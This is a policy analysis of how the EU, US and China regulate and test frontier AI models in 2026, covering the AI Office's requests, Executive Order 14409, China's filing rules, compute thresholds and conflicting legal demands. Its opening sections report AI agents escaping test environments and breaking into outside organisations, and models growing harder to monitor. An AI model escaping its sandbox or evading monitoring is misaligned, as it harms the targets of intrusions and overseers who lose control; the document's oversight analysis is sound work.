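The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. (Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but Mätzler's firm represents model providers before the Office and probably saw the letters.) EU technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen later said that about 10 companies with the most advanced models had received questions about safety and about 20 had received questions about copyright and training data. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that the recipients included Chinese companies and that the Commission enclosed guidance on carrying out an external evaluation.

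The safety questions covered security, outside testing and the monitoring of models already on the market. They came after AI agents escaped their test environments over the summer. In July, agents from an OpenAI test hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets, and Anthropic disclosed that models under test had broken into three outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily, but that the office judged the documents insufficient.

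On 6 November the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred, which ones had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according to Uuk. Virkkunen said that the companies had been reporting incidents, but that the Commission still lacked an overall view and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). She added that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. If so, a duty to report incidents has limited value, because a developer cannot report an intrusion it has not noticed.

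Some press accounts call this an investigation. Virkkunen was more careful in November, saying that requests for information always come first and that it is "also possible" to open investigations. As of early December, the Commission does not seem to have tested a model under Article 92, restricted a model or fined anyone under these powers.

If it goes further, the companies may argue that the Act does not apply. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development on a model before its provider places it on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who accepts that the rules do not apply during testing, but says they do once a model escapes and affects the EU market.

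The companies' reading seems more natural for a model that has never been sold, since breaking into a server is not "placing on the market" in any ordinary sense. The Commission can answer that the exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, although OpenAI did not mean to test its agents there. It can also cite Article 55, which covers risks from a model's "development", but that duty applies only to providers the Act already covers. The Commission's position is much stronger if the escaped agents ran on a model already for sale in the EU, because it could then treat the incident as evidence about a product on the market and would not need the official's broad interpretation.

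### Executive Order 14409

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 55. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, instead told agencies to design a voluntary framework, which Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* describes. A developer can ask the government whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can work with the government to choose those partners.

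Only cyber capability counts for the designation. The agencies must develop a classified benchmark and set the score above which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) designates a model, according to Mondaq. A model that could help design a pathogen but is poor at hacking would presumably not qualify. This is a large gap compared with the EU's list of risks. The focus on cyber capability probably reflects officials' worries in the spring, when Anthropic's Mythos had just shown how well a model can find and exploit software flaws.

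Testing capability directly is better in principle than counting FLOP, because it would cover a small model trained to break into computers and exclude a very large one without that ability. Keeping the benchmark secret prevents developers from training their models to do well or badly on its questions. But it also prevents them from running the benchmark on their own models, so they may have to ask the government whether the framework applies. WSGR Data Advisor (2026) notes that developers have limited ability to challenge a designation based on a classified record and an undefined standard.

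Earlier drafts gave the government 90 days of access. Thirty calendar days is barely longer than the 20 business days that the EU Code suggests for most evaluations, so the testers would have to prepare beforehand and run their tests in parallel. But the 30 days come before release to trusted partners, and the public release may come months later.

The order has no criteria for choosing partners. It treats covered models as useful for defence as well as dangerous, since it directs officials to help agencies and critical infrastructure operators, such as rural hospitals and community banks, get access to them where appropriate.

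The order does not let the government block a release, and it expressly rules out a mandatory licence or preclearance requirement. A developer can decline to take part or ignore officials' advice. But Mondaq warns that participation may be close to compulsory in practice. The June directive against Anthropic gave developers a good reason to take part.

The administration finalised the framework by 3 August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but the official gave no details. The text still does not seem to be public, so outsiders do not know which developers take part, whether the NSA has designated any models, or what happens if the agency finds something alarming on day 29.

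### CAISI and the White House accord

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and took its current name in June 2025. It focuses on cybersecurity and on biological and chemical weapons, so it covers more risks than the order's benchmark. But under the order, the NSA's director makes the designation, and the agencies designing the framework only have to consult Commerce through NIST.

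CAISI can test an open-weight model without its developer's consent. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of several DeepSeek models. Under a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested for comparison. Those models are old now, and an American agency has an obvious interest in the result. Still, anyone with the hardware can repeat such a test on the same weights, unlike a test that uses a classified benchmark.

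On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies agreed to police themselves through internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. The auditor could make it more than a statement of good intentions, depending on what the auditor examines. Checking whether a company followed its own procedures is much easier than finding out what its model can do, but a company can pass that check even if its procedures are too weak.

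US politics has changed more since October than the rules have. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, partly because voters were concerned about AI and data centres, according to surveys that Uuk cites from the Financial Times. They could try to replace the voluntary framework with a statutory duty, but the new Congress does not sit until January and Trump could veto a bill. The export rule BIS issued in November restricts who can rent computing power but adds no requirement to test models.

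### China's security assessment and filing

China's binding rules apply to services, regardless of model size. A company that wants to offer generative AI to the Chinese public must pass a security assessment and file with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice this includes nearly every general chatbot. The provider assesses the service itself or hires somebody to do it. The regulator's provincial office then reviews the file, which includes test questions and a list of blocked keywords, and the national office makes the decision. A total of 346 services had completed the process by March 2025.

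China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025, in force since November 2025, lists 31 risks to test for, in five groups: violations of "core socialist values" (such as inciting subversion or harming the country's image), discrimination, commercial violations such as leaking trade secrets, violations of individuals' rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks. It tests the model on at least 1,000 of these questions, and the model must answer at least 90% of them acceptably.

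The provider must also show that the model refuses at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. The second sample includes questions about China's political system, history and culture, so a company cannot pass with a chatbot that refuses to discuss anything related to China.

These pass marks suit problems that cause limited harm each time, such as a rude or politically unwelcome answer. They would be far too lenient for help with a biological weapon. If a model refuses a dangerous question 90% of the time and each attempt is independent, somebody who asks ten times has a

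1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

chance of getting an answer. Even at 95% the chance is about 40%. And the content tests do not measure whether the answer would actually work, which is the main question in the EU's assessment of weapons risks.

Of the three, only China requires a company to complete the filing before it can lawfully launch a covered service. The EU has no approval step before release, and the US order explicitly avoids one.

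### Chinese frameworks on severe risks

Chinese authorities have also written about more serious dangers, though mostly in guidance. Version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a standards committee published in September 2025 with the internet regulator's support, discusses loss of human control and the misuse of models for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It sets no test that developers must pass. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to stronger monitoring and assessment of AI risks but leaves the details to later rules.

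In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework with "yellow lines", which serve as early warnings, and "red lines", which a developer should not let a model cross. The laboratory then tested recent Chinese and American models. None crossed a red line, but the laboratory could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the method is now more useful than the results. It resembles the EU Code's approach quite closely, except that developers have no legal duty to use it.

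China's proposed export bans on malicious-code tools and on high-performance agents for attacks on infrastructure would come closest to a binding rule about dangerous capability. But they would apply only when technology leaves China, so a developer could avoid them by keeping the technology in the country.

### A model of 5 × 10^25 FLOP and 2.5 trillion parameters

Suppose a developer in Hangzhou uses 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train a closed language model with 2.5 trillion parameters. If it trains on 40 trillion tokens, about 208 billion of those parameters are active for each token, so it is a mixture-of-experts model.

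| Rule | Trigger | Does the model meet it? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | Above 10^23 FLOP and able to generate language | Yes | Documentation, copyright policy, training summary |
| EU, systemic risk | Above 10^25 FLOP | Yes, five times over | Notification, testing, risk reduction, incident reports |
| US, Executive Order 14409 | Score on a classified cyber benchmark | Unknown until the government tests it | Up to 30 days' voluntary access |
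| California, SB 53 | Above 10^26 FLOP | No | Nothing |
| China, filing | Public service that could sway opinion | Depends on the service | Assessment before launch |
| China, draft catalogue, compute | At least 10^26 FLOP | No | Nothing |
| China, draft catalogue, size | At least 2 trillion parameters | Yes | Export licence, once the draft is law |
| China, draft catalogue, ranking | Global top ten | Depends on the ranking | Export licence, once the draft is law |

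According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, the EU's 10^23 marker comes from the Commission's guidelines. The EU duties apply once the developer places the model on the Union market, so they do not apply if it sells API access only in China and Brazil. The Chinese filing rule does not apply if the developer offers the model only to its own engineers. The repealed US control on weights would not have covered the model, which used half the computation needed to trigger it.

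Further training could change the result. If the developer used another 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train the model to write software, the total would reach 10^26. The model would then meet the compute test in the draft catalogue and be exactly at California's threshold. It might also become much better at cyberattacks, but only the NSA's benchmark measures that directly.

An American developer with an identical model would face the same EU duties but no Chinese export rule. No general US federal rule would lead to an evaluation of the model before release unless the developer requested one. It is odd that a model large enough for European safety testing and Chinese export licensing can depend on its developer's goodwill for evaluation in the United States. But models above 10^25 FLOP are no longer unusual, and much of the case for the American approach is that this number may not mean very much.

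### Training compute as a measure of capability

Compute still matters, because a developer that uses a hundred times as much with the same methods will almost certainly get a better model. Compute is also the only one of these measures that a regulator can use before the model exists, which is why the EU can demand notification at the start of a training run.

But the amount needed for a given ability keeps falling. The estimate given earlier, that it halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues. If that rate has continued, the 28 months since the AI Act entered into force have reduced it by a factor of

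2^(28 ÷ 8) ≈ 11

so a developer could now match a typical 10^25 FLOP model of August 2024 with about 9 × 10^23. The rate may have changed since 2023, and it may differ between skills. Still, a threshold chosen for a particular level of danger would by now be too high by about a factor of ten.

Newer models also show that more compute does not always mean more capability. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for its weaker predecessor GPT-4.5, because it put more effort into training the model to reason after the main run. Distillation can save even more compute. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported that reinforcement learning raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on a mathematics contest to 47%, while training the same model on answers from DeepSeek's much larger R1 model raised it to 73% with much less computation. The EU's threshold counts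 the computation used to train a model, so it would probably miss most of the capability that a distilled model gains from the larger one.

The June dispute over Fable 5 gives more recent evidence about a skill that worries governments. If Anthropic was right that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, a compute threshold between them and Fable 5 would not have separated the models that could do these tasks from the ones that could not. (The tasks may have been easy.)

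A model's abilities also depend on what happens after training. The same weights can solve harder problems if the user lets the model work for longer, runs many attempts or gives it better software tools. A developer can therefore test a model in good faith and find months later that customers have got it to do things the test did not reveal. Monitoring after release, which the EU Code requires, deals with this better than any threshold could.

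Large training runs are becoming cheap enough to be common. At 40% of peak speed and an assumed $2 per chip-hour, 10^25 FLOP on H100s costs about $14 million. The EU threshold will therefore cover more and more models that are far from the frontier, and a small AI Office will have to deal with all of them.

The Commission said in May that the threshold was under review, and Article 51 lets it change the threshold without a new act of Parliament and Council. Raising it to 10^26 would cut the workload, but on Epoch AI's estimates it would also remove the presumption for every Chinese model released by October, including ones that compete with leading American models. Lowering it to keep pace with efficiency gains would bring in dozens of harmless models. A better option would be to keep using compute to identify models that warrant questions, then use a short standard set of capability tests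 to decide which need the full evaluation. Article 51 already allows this, since it refers to benchmarks as well as FLOP, but the Commission would have to choose the tests and keep them current.

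## Shared aims and conflicting demands

A Chinese developer whose model exceeds the EU's compute threshold may soon have to deal with European testers and Chinese licensing officials over the same files. Both want to keep dangerous AI from people who would misuse it, but they could give the developer incompatible orders.

### Where the aims agree

The three governments agree most clearly that criminals and terrorists should not get AI that can carry out serious cyberattacks or help make biological weapons. After President Trump met President Xi in Beijing in May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. In October, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) defended its proposed AI export controls in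 similar terms, warning in answers reprinted by ITHome that non-state actors could use malicious-code tools against everyone's security. The EU's Code of Practice makes developers assess the risks of both cyberattacks and biological weapons. The agreement is probably sincere, since no government benefits if criminals can shut down hospitals.

All three also want to protect valuable models from theft, but mostly their own. The White House has accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" theft of American technology, while Beijing has reversed the sale of an AI start-up to Meta.

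The three governments agree less about identifying who uses large amounts of compute. The US government wants to find Chinese owners, Chinese law requires providers to identify the person behind an account, and EU law imposes no general duty to check. All three would learn more from a shared register of large customers, but the US would use it to enforce a rule against Chinese companies, so China has little reason to contribute.

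Even a shared aim can lead to different rules. Suppose a developer wants to publish the weights of a model that is very good at finding software flaws. No general US federal rule prevents publication. In the EU, a developer that follows the Code must first judge that the risk is acceptable. Under China's draft catalogue, the developer could probably get an automatic licence, unless the model fell under the proposed ban on malicious-code tools.

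A company can obey two governments' prohibitions by avoiding what each forbids, but it cannot obey both governments if one orders what the other forbids. The three cases below are hypothetical, and no court or regulator has decided one like them, so the outcomes are inferences from the rules. The analysis of Chinese licensing requirements assumes that MOFCOM adopts its draft as published.

### Case 1: 2,000 H100s in Malaysia

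A developer in Hangzhou has a closed model with 2.5 trillion parameters, large enough to need a Chinese export licence. It wants to run the model on 2,000 H100s in Malaysia for customers in Southeast Asia. The chips total about 31.7 million TPP, more than two and a half times the US limit for rented compute.

China's draft makes it easier for the developer to use its own cloud abroad than a foreign company's servers. US law, by contrast, makes it easier to rent chips than to acquire them. A Chinese company needs a licence to acquire even one H100 but can rent several hundred without a licence. In the table, the rented chips are already installed in a large data centre with no other Chinese customers.

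| Arrangement | US licence for the chips? | Licence under China's draft? |
|---|---|---|
| Own 2,000 H100s in Malaysia | Yes | Automatic |
| Rent 2,000 from a Malaysian operator | Yes | Ordinary |
| Rent 700 from the same operator | Normally no | Ordinary |
| Rent 2,000 in Virginia | Not under the remote-access rule | Ordinary |
| Serve Malaysia by API from China | No new licence | None |

The Malaysian operator bears much of the legal risk. If it rents out 2,000 installed chips without a US licence, it could lose access to new ones. The developer mainly risks delay. It has to wait up to 30 working days for China's approval in principle before it can negotiate, and the operator can hardly apply for a US licence until the two have negotiated. US regulations normally allow up to 90 days for a decision, so the two procedures could take more than four months, not counting the negotiations.

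Renting 700 chips would avoid most of this. Each copy of the model needs at least 32 H100s, so 700 could hold 21 copies. But BIS could still try to restrict this smaller rental by letter. WilmerHale point out that the remote-access rule also lets BIS tell individual companies that they need a licence for specified items.

The developer could also publish the weights. It could then put copies on foreign servers without a further Chinese licence, but the US requirement for the chips would still apply. Filling its own Malaysian data centre with Huawei chips would suit the Chinese draft but go against BIS's warning about them.

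It is unclear whether a cloud counts as the developer's "own" if the developer owns the servers but a Malaysian company owns the building. It is also unclear how China will respond to the US rule. MOFCOM said in November that it was strongly dissatisfied and would take countermeasures if Washington pressed ahead, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. China's 2021 blocking rules let the ministry forbid compliance with foreign laws that it considers unjustified, and let Chinese companies sue those who comply anyway. The ministry does not seem to have used them against the remote-access rule. If it did, an operator that refused to serve the developer in order to comply with BIS might have to defend itself in a Chinese court.

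### Case 2: European testers and a Chinese checkpoint

The same developer used 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train its model, five times the EU threshold, and sells API access in the EU from servers in China. The AI Office first tests the model through the API, but the model refuses many of the dangerous requests. The office then asks for source code and a checkpoint from before the developer trained the model to refuse.

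EU and Chinese demands could conflict directly. The European Commission can fine a provider that does not give it access for an evaluation, but China's draft would require an export licence for both the code and the checkpoint, and the Ministry of Commerce might refuse it.

China's Data Security Law already creates part of the problem, because it bans giving data to foreign courts or police without approval. The EU's AI Office investigates companies and the Commission can fine them, so the developer cannot safely assume that the law does not apply just because the AI Office is not a police force.

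The developer has a better argument that the draft catalogue would not cover the request. China's technology-trade regulations define an export as a transfer through trade, investment, or economic and technical cooperation. Handing a file to a regulator under threat of a fine is none of these in the ordinary sense. But the argument would protect the developer only if MOFCOM agreed, and the ministry has not addressed the question.

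Citing Chinese law may not help a company much in resisting an EU demand for data. In 2024 Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, asked the EU's General Court to suspend a Commission demand for data held in China, arguing that complying could breach Chinese law. The court's president refused. The ruling was interim and concerned the EU's foreign-subsidies law, so it does not settle what would happen under the AI Act.

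The easiest solution is to keep the checkpoint in China, where the developer could run it and give the AI Office access through a private API. This would not count as an export under the draft, and the testers could learn what the model does without its refusals. But they would have to trust that the developer had connected them to the right model, and they could not retrain it freely.

If the testers need closer access, the developer could install the checkpoint on its own servers in the EU, probably under an automatic licence, and let them work there under supervision. The Commission would also not have to find the 32 or more H100s needed to hold the model. It is uncertain whether MOFCOM would still regard the developer as controlling the model.

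The developer could also apply for an ordinary licence, and the Commission could set a deadline that allows for the nine weeks or more this may take. If MOFCOM refused, the developer might have to leave the EU market, and its European customers would have to find another model. An American developer facing the same request would probably not need a US licence, because BIS has repealed its control on weights. The AI Office should therefore be careful about treating a Chinese developer's slow answer as a sign that it has something to hide.

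### Case 3: a US order and a European investigation

The June 2026 directive, which barred foreign nationals from two Claude models, ended about a month before the Commission gained its powers to test models, so the two did not conflict. But in 2027 the US government could issue a similar order about a new model after someone reports a jailbreak, when European companies have built the model into their products and the AI Office is already investigating the same jailbreak.

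The companies would lose the model within hours and probably bear most of the immediate cost, since providers' standard terms usually limit the providers' liability. They could switch to an older model from the same provider if the order left older models available, as it did in June. A company that wanted a model Washington could not switch off would need open weights, and in July Transpacifica wrote that Chinese developers supplied practically all the up-to-date open language models. A European company that used a Chinese model to avoid exposure to US orders would depend on MOFCOM for later versions.

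In the investigation, EU law could require the provider to give the AI Office access to its model, while the US order would forbid it to let the office's staff use the model. The provider would almost certainly obey the US order, because its executives and servers are in the United States. The Commission could fine the provider, but a fine would not give the testers access.

The obvious solution is a US licence for named European officials. The US Commerce Department did something similar on 26 June, when it let foreign employees of listed organisations use Mythos 5. The Commission could also choose American citizens as its outside experts, since an order like the one in June would not bar them. But choosing experts by US nationality would be awkward for a European regulator, and a new order might restrict what those experts could report.

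The AI Office might instead ask for the provider's existing test results, or ask the US testing body CAISI to share its own. It could get these results quickly if the order covered only use of the model. But it could not run its own tests, so when Washington lifted the order, it might have to rely on others' results to decide whether the model was safe for Europe.

The EU's blocking statute would not solve the problem. It forbids EU companies from complying with certain US laws, mainly on Cuba and Iran, and does not list US export regulations. Even if the EU added them, the weights would still be on American servers, and a European subsidiary would face conflicting obligations under EU and US law.

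Nobody knows whether a US court would uphold such an order, because querying a model may not count as an export. Nobody knows either whether the European Commission would fine a provider for obeying it.

### The US–China AI dialogue

Trump and Xi agreed in May to hold talks between their governments on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The previous official talks were held in Geneva in May 2024. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) blame their failure partly on who attended. The United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign-policy officials, so the discussion drifted into politics and trade.

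At their Washington summit in September, the U.S. and Chinese leaders agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a round in November, and to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives these terms, and Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports much the same from the White House. According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, Bessent said future discussions could cover uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. In a November speech quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. China's public summary does not mention testing.

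The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the US remote-access rule took effect. The Chinese account included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, but CNA found no mention of chips in it. Bessent said afterwards that both leaders wanted humans to always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks mentions this.

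Neither government seems to have reported a separate November session of the dialogue. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, the two governments had not announced a date for one, said who would staff the incident channel, or defined what counted as an incident, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

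The incident channel could be useful even if the dialogue achieves little else. If an AI agent escaped from a test in California and broke into a government server in Chengdu, Chinese officials might mistake this for an attack by the US government. A prompt explanation could stop them from retaliating. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who worries about this kind of mistake and argues that the two countries still lack shared criteria for giving notice. But the channel would help only if the developer had noticed the escape and told Washington.

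Beijing may not currently know whom to talk to in the US government. Bessent has publicly criticised the Commerce Department's delays in restricting certain chips. Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA that China sees an internal fight in Washington, and that a scandal over allegedly diverted Nvidia chips has probably reduced the chance of talks on AI safety.

Unofficial talks have been steadier. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds on AI and security since October 2019, according to the Tsinghua centre's *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (2026). Each side has also published three reports on AI terminology, which matters because officials cannot agree on when to report an incident if they define "incident" differently.

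### Other channels

The EU does not take part in the US–China dialogue, so that dialogue offers no obvious way to settle the second and third cases. The EU and the United States used to discuss AI in their Trade and Technology Council, which last met in April 2024 and set up contacts between the AI Office and the US institute that is now CAISI. In an August 2025 joint statement on trade, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and planned to adopt technology-security requirements in line with US ones.

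If the EU turned that plan into law, EU rules might require European data centres to check for Chinese customers. This could give the data centres a firmer legal basis for processing the personal data that American suppliers ask them to check. But the statement is a political commitment, and neither it nor any publicly known EU–US agreement covers what happens when a US order cuts Europeans off from a hosted model.

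The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, founded in November 2024 and since renamed, brings together government testing bodies from the EU, the United States, Britain, Japan and several other countries. Its members run joint tests and compare methods. In the third case, it would be a natural place for CAISI to share results with the AI Office, but it cannot force a developer to open its model or the US government to waive an order. The network is less useful in the second case because China is not a member.

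China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. If Malaysia were a member, the Hangzhou developer might get some of the extra support that MOFCOM has promised for members' joint work, though a purely commercial service may not qualify. Membership would not affect the US licence. Asia Times (2026) cites Chinese commentary about AI partnerships that China formed with 28 countries, mostly from the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July. Those countries are not necessarily members of the organisation.

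China also wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, as Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports. Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, so the two governments are unlikely to settle licensing disputes at the UN.

Some EU governments talk to Beijing directly. In November, the Netherlands, home of the chip-equipment maker ASML, issued a joint statement with China supporting the UN's role in governing military AI and continued talks on export controls, according to the Egyptian outlet El Balad, which cites the South China Morning Post. The Dutch foreign minister also said export controls are his country's own decision. Beijing can therefore discuss chipmaking machines with the Dutch government, but it has to deal with the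 European Commission about testing models.

### Recognising each other's tests

Under mutual recognition, one regulator would accept another's tests instead of repeating them. The EU and the United States already do this for inspections of medicine factories. They signed the original agreement in 1998 but did not fully apply it to human medicines until 2019. The AI Act lets the EU make similar arrangements for assessing high-risk AI systems, but it has no equivalent provision for general-purpose models.

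Mutual recognition would make the second and third cases much easier. Chinese and American bodies would each test their own country's model, and the AI Office would receive the results instead of access to the model. This would also save time for evaluators, who are scarce, and for developers, who would wait 12 weeks if three regulators each took 20 business days and worked one after another.

The three governments test for different things. If a Chinese filing shows that a chatbot gives acceptable answers about politics, the EU's AI Office learns almost nothing about the chatbot's biological weapons risk. The US benchmark for cyberattacks is secret, so European officials could not judge how good it is. A government may also test its own country's leading developers less strictly, particularly if it wants them to win customers abroad.

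Separate tests also catch more mistakes. If each regulator has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous ability and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is

0.2^3 = 0.8%

If the other two rely on one regulator's result, it is 20%. In practice the advantage would be smaller, because testers use similar methods and tend to miss the same things, but it is still a strong argument against full recognition for the most serious risks.

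Shared compute thresholds are a less ambitious aim. If the EU adopted the threshold of 10^26 operations already used in China's draft and California's SB 53, developers would have fewer thresholds to track, but they would still need a common way to count operations. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model and another 2 × 10^25 to generate artificial training data. The EU's guidelines generally count the compute used to generate such data, which brings the total to 1.1 × 10^26. If China counted only the training itself, the same model would fall below the threshold. Agreeing on how to count would help even if the thresholds stayed different, and it would not require any government to trust another's tests.

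### Keeping safety talks apart from export controls

MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep the US–China dialogue away from export controls, open-source policy and access to American models. They propose regular exchanges between technical experts, in which neither side makes its safety measures conditional on concessions from the other. They borrow this idea of "parallel" action from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. In 2024 China and the United States both affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and neither made its policy depend on the other's promise.

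Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants the dialogue to produce agreements that would probably place some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. But he wants to keep export controls out of the talks. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua similarly told AFP that discussing chips in separate meetings might improve the atmosphere. Sun's colleague Xiao Qian (2026), writing in *Foreign Policy*, argues that continued dialogue can build technical trust even though strategic competition will continue.

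This is good advice for the agenda, because a dispute over chips could easily end talks about biological weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander also warn that Beijing would see pressure on its open models as an attempt to hold back its industry, and they seem to be right.

It will be hard to keep the subjects fully apart, however. Bessent leads the public case for the dialogue on the US side, and his department wrote the remote-access rule. Export controls can also restrict what experts may show one another. China's draft would require licences to export technology for finding software vulnerabilities, which is much of what a cyber evaluation measures, so a Chinese expert who gave American testers a useful tool might need a licence. US export rules can cover technical information too. MOFCOM already proposes automatic licences for technology that companies need to export for joint research abroad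 or international standard-setting. It could add official safety testing to that list without changing any rule on chips.
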